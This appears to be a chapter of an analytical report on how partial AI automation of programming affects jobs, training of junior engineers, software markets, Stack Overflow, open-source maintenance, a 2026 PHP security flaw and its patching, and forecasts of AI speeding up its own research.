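Companies announce AI layoffs more often than we would expect from these results. Eadicicco reports in *AI is changing this job so fast* that AI was the reason employers cited most often for job cuts in April 2026, for the second month in a row. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several such announcements and found a more ordinary explanation for each.

The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. About 150 of those jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work, whereas cuts driven by AI should have affected programmers throughout the company. When the software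 company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, it also announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reporters attributed the layoffs to AI, but the chief executive denied that it had played any part.

New York asks employers to state on its mass-layoff forms whether automation was a cause. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may underreport automation on the form, just as they may exaggerate it to investors. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI because it sounds better than financial trouble. Neither the forms nor the announcements give a reliable count, but they differ so much that the announcements deserve little weight.

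People can also lose their jobs to AI before it can do their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Crane and Soto similarly argue that a firm that expects AI to replace coders soon may stop recruiting now, to avoid the cost of hiring people and then dismissing them. One impressive demonstration could therefore cause a sudden drop in hiring without any change in what AI does at work, and hiring could recover just as quickly if the technology fell short of expectations.

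### Will deciding and delivering stay human?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that better AI won't cause mass layoffs of software engineers either. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Software work consists of deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will answer for.
2. AI has already compressed most of the execution.
3. Deciding and delivering require a deep understanding of users, the business and the code, as well as a person who is accountable. More capable models won't remove these needs.
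4. So even instant, perfect execution would change little, and cheaper software will increase demand for the people who do the rest.

Engineers spend less time coding than outsiders imagine, with studies putting the share at anywhere from 9% to 61% of their working time. If coding took no time, an engineer's output would rise by a factor of 1.1 to 2.6. A rise by a factor of 2.6 would cut employment to 62% of its old level if prices fell in proportion and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5. The fourth step therefore holds only if demand is elastic or coding is a small part of the job.

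Hiring at the large technology companies only partly fits the argument. Hiring of product managers fell by 39% and hiring of engineers by only 11%, and each product manager now works with 22% more engineers than in 2019. If AI mainly reduced the work of building software, companies should want relatively more product managers, who decide what to build. SignalFire attributes the steeper fall in product manager hiring to companies having built up too many layers of coordination. Engineers may also be making more of the decisions themselves. In either case, people can still make the decisions while fewer of them specialise in doing so.

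The outer layers are also becoming more automated. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) describes agents that write tests, answer reviewers' comments and carry out sequences of steps on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this but argue that once AI can make a decision, making it no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder decisions and software keeps getting more complex.

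That may be true of the work, but it doesn't settle how many people will do it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. One crane operator can do the work of many labourers. Similarly, even if the law requires somebody to answer for a payment system, that could be one engineer rather than fifty.

Another objection is that people who aren't engineers will do much of the new work. Schmidt (2026) argues that more software doesn't necessarily mean more developers, and *Jevons Inversion* predicts that people who couldn't write a function by hand will build the small tools that nobody bothered to build before. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL were also expected to let non-engineers program, but that programming remained a profession because the hard part is judgment. The comparison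 is imperfect, since those languages still required precise instructions and an agent can work from a vague request.

Up to 2026, their account fits experienced engineers well. It is less reassuring for beginners, whose work was mostly execution. They acknowledge that individual careers may suffer even if total demand stays strong. The lack of mass layoffs is good evidence about intermediate systems but poor evidence about full automation, which nobody has experienced yet.

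### Less typing, more supervision

A developer's day now involves describing tasks to several agents, checking their progress and reading what they produce. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a collection of recorded sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. The developers most often wanted help understanding existing code (19% of requests), ahead of writing new code (13%). They had volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Willison has said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

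Job interviews have changed more slowly than the work itself. Eadicicco describes a developer, David Barajas, who had five or six interviews over six to eight months. None of the interviewers asked to see how he works with AI, and some made him share his screen to prove he wasn't using it. Companies banned AI in interviews to prevent cheating, so they test candidates on coding by hand and then employ them to supervise agents. Another company insisted on experience with the programming tool Ruby on Rails, then dropped the requirement three weeks later because AI could translate from other languages.

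Some employers now ask candidates to compare designs, a task they once reserved for senior applicants. Others allow AI during the test or invite candidates to work on site for half a day. These changes may make getting hired harder for beginners, who have had little chance to practise judging designs.

### Where will the next senior engineers come from?

New engineers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months writing routine code, running tests and fixing simple bugs while a mentor taught them how real systems behave. The routine work helped pay for their training. If AI does that work more cheaply, a company has to cover more of the training cost itself, and the engineer may then leave for a rival. Each company is better off hiring engineers someone else has trained, but they can't all do that.

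Cutting junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior engineers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 seniors, and 5% of them leave each year. It hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them become senior after six years, so the number of seniors is stable. If the industry cuts junior hiring by 65%, to 35 a year, the number of seniors doesn't change for six years. After that, only 17 or 18 juniors become senior each year, and the number of seniors falls to about 850 over the next five years. Technology hiring crashed in early 2023, so on these assumptions a shortage would begin around 2029.

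There is no good evidence yet of a shortage of senior engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports that hiring managers struggle to find highly skilled senior engineers, but SignalFire finds more experienced candidates per job opening than at any time in the past decade. Both could be right if employers want skills that few experienced people have. Even if there were a shortage in 2026, it could hardly result from the recent cuts in junior hiring, because most of today's senior engineers started work long before those cuts.

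Beginners may also learn in other ways. IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring in the United States and giving new developers more work with customers. Recent graduates of the top US computer science programmes are twice as likely to be founders as those who graduated in 2022, and running a startup teaches some of what a mentor would have taught. It's less clear whether people who rely on agents from the start will learn to debug and criticise a design. Alenezi cites researchers who fear that these skills, which developers need most when an agent fails, will fade.

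Companies that have stopped training beginners are, in effect, betting on how fast AI will improve. If agents can do senior engineers' work by about 2030, a shortage of senior engineers will hardly matter. If progress stalls before agents reach that level, these companies will need senior engineers they didn't train, and training them will take years.

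## What has partial automation done to software markets, open source and security?

A software company can lose business to an AI that could never replace it, because most customers use only a few of a product's functions, and an agent working with someone who knows the job may be able to supply those. AI that automates only part of programming can also disrupt the shared websites and open-source code that programmers rely on, and the work of keeping servers secure.

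### When is it cheaper to build than to buy?

Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying software with the cost of building it, for one customer and one task. The cost of buying is the subscription price plus integration, administration and lock-in (the cost of depending on the vendor). The cost of building covers the first version, checking it, migrating from the old product, hosting, upkeep and the expected cost of failure. The customer should build if building costs less, after allowing for hard-to-price factors such as convenience and trust.

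Suppose a library pays $12 a month for each of its 25 staff to use a program that plans their shifts. It needs only a calendar, a way to swap shifts and a monthly file for the payroll office. The costs over three years might look like this:

| Buying | Cost | Building | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $10,800 | First version | $400 |
| Integration | $500 | Checking | $2,000 |
| Administration | $1,500 | Migration | $800 |
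| Lock-in | $1,200 | Hosting | $720 |
| | | Upkeep, two hours a month | $4,320 |
| | | 10% chance of a $20,000 failure | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$14,000** | **Total** | **$10,240** |

Before coding agents, the first version might have taken a developer 200 hours at $60 an hour. Building would then have cost $21,840, and the library would have been right to keep its subscription. Agents have made building cheaper than subscribing, but even free code would now save only another $400. Upkeep matters much more. If it took four hours a month instead of two, building would cost $14,560 and the subscription would be cheaper again.

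The vendor could also keep the library's business by cutting its price by 35%, but the vendor's income would then fall even though nobody had cancelled. Malo and colleagues think pressure on prices may well be the first effect vendors notice, because a customer who could plausibly build a tool can bargain harder.

Large products are much better protected. In the autumn of 2026, a group of developers and their agents began reproducing 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, as an open-source collection called the Craft suite. Within 12 days they had 2.6 million lines of code. The project's plans describe every program as an early version and put the typical one at 50% ready for real work. Writing code this fast lowers the cost of coding a replacement, but a firm that depends on AutoCAD would still have to pay the other costs of building one.

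### Are customers leaving?

In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey asked organisations in 97 countries about their software purchases. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of the 1,719 respondents, weighted by the size of their countries' economies, said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the functionality with coding agents.

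The shift may be smaller than it sounds, because the survey counts an organisation that skipped one small purchase the same as one that stopped buying software. If every organisation had considered 50 purchases and 32% of organisations had skipped just one, they would have skipped only 0.64% of all the purchases considered. The survey also doesn't show whether the replacements worked or whether anyone still uses them.

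US national accounts, however, are hard to reconcile with a general move away from software vendors. Packaged software, which vendors sell ready-made, rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%, but that figure may miss some of the change because government statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If a team builds twice as many tools for the same salaries, the measured value stays the same.

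Developers' accounts of what they build also suggest a limited effect. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 77% of respondents who built software for their own organisations wrote small scripts and 63% made internal tools, but only 19% said they were replacing paid vendors. Many of the scripts probably do jobs that nobody had bought software for.

Malo and colleagues also tracked yearly installations through Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Postman, a commercial tool for testing connections between programs, more than doubled its installations between 2019 and 2026. Bruno, a free alternative whose development began before ChatGPT came out, went from almost none to 54% of Postman's total. Many new phone apps likewise attracted little extra use, so a larger supply of alternatives is weak evidence of how many customers have switched.

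### What investors can see before customers act

Software shares can fall before any customer cancels, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead. In the simplest formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the yearly growth they expect. With *r* at 10% and *g* at 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, that drops to about 14 times, a fall of 43%, even if every customer has renewed. A sharp drop in software shares would therefore be evidence of what investors expect from AI, but only weak evidence of what AI has already done.

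Freelance marketplaces, where companies hire people for single jobs, have lost business, and their share prices have fallen. In the latest quarter that Malo and colleagues examined in 2026, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue was down 15.5%. Its managers partly blamed AI. Upwork lost 4.1% of its active clients, but its adjusted profit rose 12.3%. Much of the decline in both share prices began before coding agents arrived, and both companies sell many services besides programming, so investors were reacting to more than the loss of software work.

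Software publishers are the companies most directly exposed to customers who build their own software. Yet in August 2026 they still employed about 653,000 people in the United States, less than 2% below their November 2022 peak.

### How Stack Overflow emptied

Vendors have kept most of their customers, but Stack Overflow has lost nearly all of its new questions. Programmers used to post problems on the site for volunteers to answer in public. Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), and fell to 986 in September 2026.

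AI can't have started Stack Overflow's decline, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates to around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026* (Fernandez, 2026) collects yearly totals from the site's public database. Questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8% a year. The total then dropped by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, to 109,000.

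If questions had kept falling at the earlier rate, people would still have asked just over a million in 2025. More than half of the fall since 2016 would therefore have happened anyway, but the site would still have been busy. Malo and colleagues cite research that found an extra drop after ChatGPT's release compared with similar forums, which is better evidence that AI caused part of the later collapse. The site's strict moderation, which put some people off asking, may also have contributed. PPC Land mentions both causes but can't separate them.

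Short programming questions were an easy market for AI to take. A developer can usually test an answer by running the code, and a wrong one wastes only a minute or two. Chatbots were therefore worth using even at a low success rate, while they still failed at most larger jobs. Switching to them also required no migration, contract or maintenance.

A developer who asks a chatbot probably benefits, but the answer usually helps only that developer, while an answer on Stack Overflow stayed online for everyone who later had the same problem. This loss is smaller than the drop in Stack Overflow questions suggests, since many of the missing questions would have repeated old ones. It matters most for new tools, whose quirks nobody has yet explained in public.

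### Cheap contributions and expensive checking

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, depends on people too. Its maintainers, who are often unpaid, decide which changes to accept, investigate bug reports and release new versions. AI has made contributing much easier, but it has not reduced the number of contributions that maintainers must decide on.

Malo and colleagues found that uploads of code to public projects on GitHub were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had previously averaged 15% a year. In September 2026 they counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year before. Some of that increase comes from changes in how people credit AI tools, and much of the code is in personal projects, where no maintainer has to read it. Still, even a small rise in submissions to a busy project can overwhelm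 its maintainers.

PHP, a programming language that runs behind about 70% of websites, shows how few people may be available to handle security reports. Its foundation has one full-time employee (its executive director) and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* reports that between July and the autumn of 2026, PHP's security team disclosed 15 flaws and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

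So for each published flaw, the team handled more than six reports that led to nothing new. If each took two hours to rule out, the team spent five weeks of full-time work on them. It can't ignore doubtful reports, because one might describe a real danger. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells volunteers that a report is "a claim, not a verdict", and that they should check with the person who sent it whether the claim is true.

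AI can do some of this checking. PHP's security team uses it to test reports and group those with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant to help secure the many open-source projects built around the language. A month later, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described the new team's first work, which included scanning those projects and recruiting volunteers. The scanning gives maintainers more reports to judge, though those the team has already checked are more likely to be sound.

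AI may also weaken open-source maintainers' reasons for doing the work. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and others that predicts this harm, though nobody has yet measured it. In the model, people who use open-source code through AI give its maintainers less feedback and fewer of the other returns that support them. For example, a developer who reads a project's instructions may report a mistake in them or later hire the author. If an agent chooses the code and reads the instructions, the developer may never learn the project's name.

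If it is right, it also matters for the library's shift planner. An agent can build the first version so cheaply partly because it can assemble components that other people maintain. If those people stop, the planner will cost the library more to maintain. Newer alternatives to commercial products may be fragile for the same reason. In a small sample that Malo and colleagues examined, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT, although the older projects had years longer to recruit them.

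### From a suspicion to an emergency

In October 2026, a fault in PHP showed what happens when finding flaws becomes much faster than repairing them. PHP had its first outside security audit in years in 2024. While working on the results, a developer noticed signs of a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. According to @IT, nobody knew how an attacker could use it, clearer problems came first, and the proposed repairs might have broken existing programs. The developers couldn't agree on one.

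On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began a new audit at the PHP Foundation's request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), Calif's researchers used an OpenAI model. By 11 August, 12 days later, one of them had shown that the old problem could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause that day. The repair was the team's top priority, but it required major changes to the core of PHP and was not ready until 21 October, another 71 days later.

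The 12 days make the AI look somewhat better than it was, because a person chose where to look, starting from the clue that developers had found two years earlier. The 71 days include checking that the repair would not break millions of websites, where a mistake could do as much damage as the flaw.

The developers had planned to publish the fix on 22 October so that everyone could install it at once, but details leaked on the 20th and they brought the release forward a day. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports the foundation's complaint that Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration and that the security company Chainguard released fixed software too early. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, so an early release puts everyone still waiting for the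 fix at risk.

Many organisations shut down their websites rather than take that risk. They included the Port of Rotterdam and services of Japan's Finance Ministry, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) explains why it took down a platform on which volunteers run tools for Wikipedia and its sister projects. The volunteers maintain their own software, so the foundation couldn't be sure they had all installed the repair, and one unrepaired tool could endanger the rest. The shutdown also removed programs that fight abuse on the sites.

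### Who installed the repair

How quickly a website got the repair depended mostly on who had to install it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that were not yet showing a repaired version on 22 October. On five networks whose hosting companies update PHP for their customers, 96% of sites showed one within two days of the release. On cloud servers that owners have to update themselves, 13% did within two days and 23% within two weeks. The true figures are somewhat higher, because some repairs don't change the version number that a server reports.

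AI that shortens an attack from days to hours mainly endangers the people who already update promptly. An attacker who needed two weeks to prepare would have found 77% of the cloud websites unrepaired, and one who needed two days would have found 87%, so speed made little difference on these neglected servers. On the managed networks, an attacker would have found only about 4% unrepaired after either delay, but nearly all of them unrepaired in the first hours.

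Some of the remaining servers may never get the fix. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. Moving to a supported version can mean rewriting parts of a website, and the owner may have abandoned or forgotten the site.

AI could help with that rewriting, but a lack of technical skill isn't the main reason people delay. IPinfo also followed 643 university web addresses when Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting a certificate that most of them used. The share still using it fell from 88% to 9% in a week because the websites would otherwise have stopped working properly for visitors, a deadline that installing a PHP repair didn't have.

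### Was it a disaster or a success?

According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), decoy servers run by Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the official release, and the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed real attacks by the 26th. But that day SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread break-ins, and one security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government. The worst confirmed cases came later. In November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that hackers with suspected links to China had broken into a network connected to the US government, and that investigators had found dozens of compromised firewalls.

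About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks and a handful of confirmed break-ins. One reason for the low number of break-ins is that an attack that works in a laboratory often fails on a real server, whose memory is arranged differently. AI had also increased the number of attackers, but Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the attack programs in circulation came from AI users who didn't know enough to make them work.

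By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins can't settle that question, because it is partly due to the shutdowns and the rush to install patches, and some break-ins may still be undiscovered. In October, one security company said it had a reliable attack against ordinary servers but did not publish it. The danger was real, but the flaw was much harder to exploit than the first headlines suggested.

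OpenAI regards the episode as a success for defenders. It argues that they have a limited period, which it calls the "Defender's Window", to find and repair flaws with the best models before attackers have models as good. Tom's Hardware, however, raises the possibility that nobody would ever have worked out how to use the flaw without AI. That is less persuasive given that OpenAI's researchers found the same cause on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack PHP within two weeks. A hostile team with similar tools could probably have done it too, and would not have told the foundation.

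The defenders' argument depends on repairs keeping up. IPinfo counts more than 17,000 newly published software flaws in the United States' national database in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Another set of critical repairs for PHP was ready on 19 November, when more than half of the servers exposed in October were still unrepaired. The flaws they fixed affected only unusual set-ups, but owners still had to find out whether theirs was one.

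Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. The PHP Foundation has asked for steady funding from the companies and governments that rely on PHP. It is also revising its procedures so that a vote could settle a disagreement like the one that stalled the repair in 2024. At the foundation, people still work on every repair and make every decision about it.

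### Why the order of progress matters

Stack Overflow lost most of its questions while software vendors kept their sales, although models from the same AI companies threatened both. To replace Stack Overflow, a model only has to answer short questions, and the person asking can check the answer. Software vendors also maintain their products, connect them to other systems and take responsibility when they fail, so free code replaces only part of what a subscription pays for.

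Measures of AI's overall ability are therefore a poor guide to when a particular business or institution will be in trouble. That depends on when AI becomes good enough at the one skill people relied on the business or institution for. This can happen early, as it did with programming questions, or late, as it may with payroll systems, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

When two skills work against each other, AI can cause trouble by improving at one before the other. Plausible reports of flaws became easy to write before they became easy to check, and maintainers had to do the extra checking. If AI had learned to repair old code safely before it learned to find ways of attacking it, PHP's developers might have fixed the memory problem in 2024, when it was still only a suspicion. Faster repairs would still have left the cloud servers exposed, because most of their owners didn't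 install a working repair in the two weeks they had it.

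## Could the last steps to full automation come suddenly?

Suppose a software project takes a team 100 days, and AI then takes over a share *f* of that work and does it in no time. People still need 100 × (1 − *f*) days for the rest, so the team's speed rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *f*)

Automating 50% of the work doubles the team's speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. On a 100-day project, automating the first 10% saves ten days and makes the team only 11% faster, while going from 90% to 99% saves nine days and makes the team ten times as fast as it was at 90%.

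If *f* rises by ten percentage points a year from 50%, speed goes from 2 times the original to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and in the fifth year it has no limit. By AI Impacts' measure, the step from 5 to 10 is a jump of about 1.3 years beyond the earlier trend (treated as exponential growth), even though AI took over the work at a constant rate. The surge matters to a team with a long list of projects, but a client waiting for one project would notice nothing odd, because the wait gets ten days shorter every year.

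Progress can also be steady without ending in a surge. If AI takes over half of the remaining work each year, *f* rises from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%, and speed doubles every year with no jump. So the surge depends on the last tasks being about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

### What the formula leaves out

*f* is a share of working time, which can be very different from a share of code, such as the more than 80% that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits to Claude. If coding takes up 40% of an engineer's time and AI does 80% of it, *f* is 32%, and the engineer works about 1.5 times as fast rather than five times.

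The formula also assumes that only the remaining human work limits output. In the last column of this table, AI takes a tenth of the time a person would.

| Share of work automated | Speed if AI takes no time | Speed if AI takes a tenth of human time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

The last column also applies if AI works instantly but people spend six minutes checking each hour's worth of its work. This checking alone removes most of the surge. If the team then stopped checking, its speed at 99% automation would jump from 9 to 100 without any change in the AI.

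Finally, the formula assumes that people spend the time they save on the rest of the same project, but they often start something else. Anthropic describes a surge in new ideas, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than they have time to pursue. If a team at 90% automation spends half its hours on this new work, it finishes its original projects five times as fast instead of ten times.

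### When AI speeds up its own development

A surge could also happen if *f* itself rose faster. Developing AI is partly programming, so AI that programs well can help people make better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why such an explosion might not follow.

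Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a model of a given ability takes little computing power to train. By one measure it has risen 700-fold since 2019. Each gain affects later ones in two ways. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next ones may take more work. But efficient training also produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find the next improvement. Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra people or computing power, if

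*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

A 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of new efficiency gains by *a*% and raises AI's capability by *c*%. A 1% increase in capability raises the rate of new efficiency gains by *b*%.

In industries from farming to computer chips, *a* is well below 1, so whether progress slows or accelerates depends on the strength of the loop through AI, *b* × *c*. A moderate difference in that strength can change the outcome. In an invented example where *a* is 0.3, a loop that adds 0.5 brings the total to 0.8, and the growth rate of efficiency falls by 13% each time efficiency doubles. If the loop adds 0.9 instead, the total is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling.

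Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of the time horizon would therefore have to double research productivity, but so far each has raised it by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so progress could still become self-sustaining soon. But they based the 9% on engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, which have usually been too high.

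Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research. A company that also hires more people and buys more chips can progress faster every year without an explosion, so its acceleration alone is not evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

A shortage of computing power can weaken the loop even after it has become strong. Researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments can occupy thousands of chips for days. If agents produce ten times as many promising ideas but a company can run only twice as many experiments, most of the ideas have to wait. A shortage of data, or of people for the tasks AI can't do, would have a similar effect. Progress might then speed up for a while and slow down again.

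How suddenly the last steps come also depends on how long each cycle of AI improvement takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this cycle using three factors: how much research benefits from better AI, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long a gain takes to feed back into research. Suppose each improved model makes research 20% more productive, and improvements don't get harder. If training a model and releasing it to researchers takes six months, productivity rises by 44% in a year. If it takes one month, productivity rises almost ninefold.

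AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, as long as people can evaluate and use AI's contributions quickly. METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic for missing this point.

A faster loop might also improve abilities other than the ones needed to finish automating programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability at optimising AI research from the broader abilities the economy needs. An AI could become very good at making training code run faster without getting better at finding out what a library's members want.

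### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

The unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. At that pace, it would reach 69% in May 2027, 92% in December 2027 and 100% by March 2028. The formula gives a speedup on these tasks of 1.3 for March 2026 and 1.9 for October, and would give 3.2 for May 2027 and 12.5 for December 2027. But this projection extends a straight line through only two points, and success rates usually flatten out before they reach 100%. The speedups also leave out the time people spend checking which attempts succeeded.

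The mix of tasks changed as well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The effect could be large, because success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. If monitoring went from 20% to 50% of a workload and inference code made up the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the AI didn't improve. But OpenAI also said in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

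People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections come from a small group, but they suggest that AI is starting to do more in research than carry out instructions.

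Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's success rate is much higher, but it measures something different. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as successful if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. It didn't sort the tasks by how long they would take a person.

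Anthropic's other tests show a large gap between carrying out research and directing it. The company gives each new model the code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but the models can be compared fairly because they all started from the same code.

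Anthropic tested models' judgment by asking them what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A judge model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often catch a researcher's mistakes, but a company that let them make every decision would also lose many of the researcher's good decisions.

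Evidence on the overall pace of progress is harder to get. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, Infobae reports, which implies that the pace would have risen by about 20% without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But it warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

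OpenAI's comparable figures show a much smaller change. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two indexes use different tests. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

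Progress at both companies has therefore risen far less than AI's share of the labour, as one would expect if the remaining human work and computing power are bottlenecks. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress. Some effects may also be delayed, because a model released in November reflects months of earlier research.

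### Why forecasts differ by a decade or more

Few forecasts are about full automation of programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead predicts when there will be an "automated coder", which it defines as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its engineers were still useful and other staff still decided what to build. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

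The group's original model relied on time horizons, and its result depended heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing this assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A simpler calculation shows why. It starts from the 17-hour horizon measured in spring 2026 and a first doubling time of 131 days.

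| How long each doubling takes | Horizon reaches one working year | Horizon reaches 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | Early 2028 | Around the end of 2028 |
| The same time | Autumn 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 10% more time than the one before | Summer 2029 | 2035 |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect something like this, because the general skills needed for tasks of several weeks should also be enough for tasks of several months. That would make the last steps sudden even if the feedback loop were weak. But the data so far can't reliably distinguish between the three rows. Longer projects may also need skills that shorter ones don't, as the history of Scalyr suggests.

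In the latest version of its forecast, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to a different trend, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that engineers already work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028. If engineers currently gain only 20%, it comes a year later. If the gain doubles every ten months, it comes almost two years later. These forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown.

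METR's alternative to the original AI Futures model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. That date is later than 2028 partly because AI research includes choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding. With fewer assumptions, METR's model is easier to check, but it could still leave out something important.

OpenAI's March 2028 target is for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company says it met its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which is some evidence that its targets are realistic. But it relied on its own measurements to judge this, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months had needed a human to intervene at least once.

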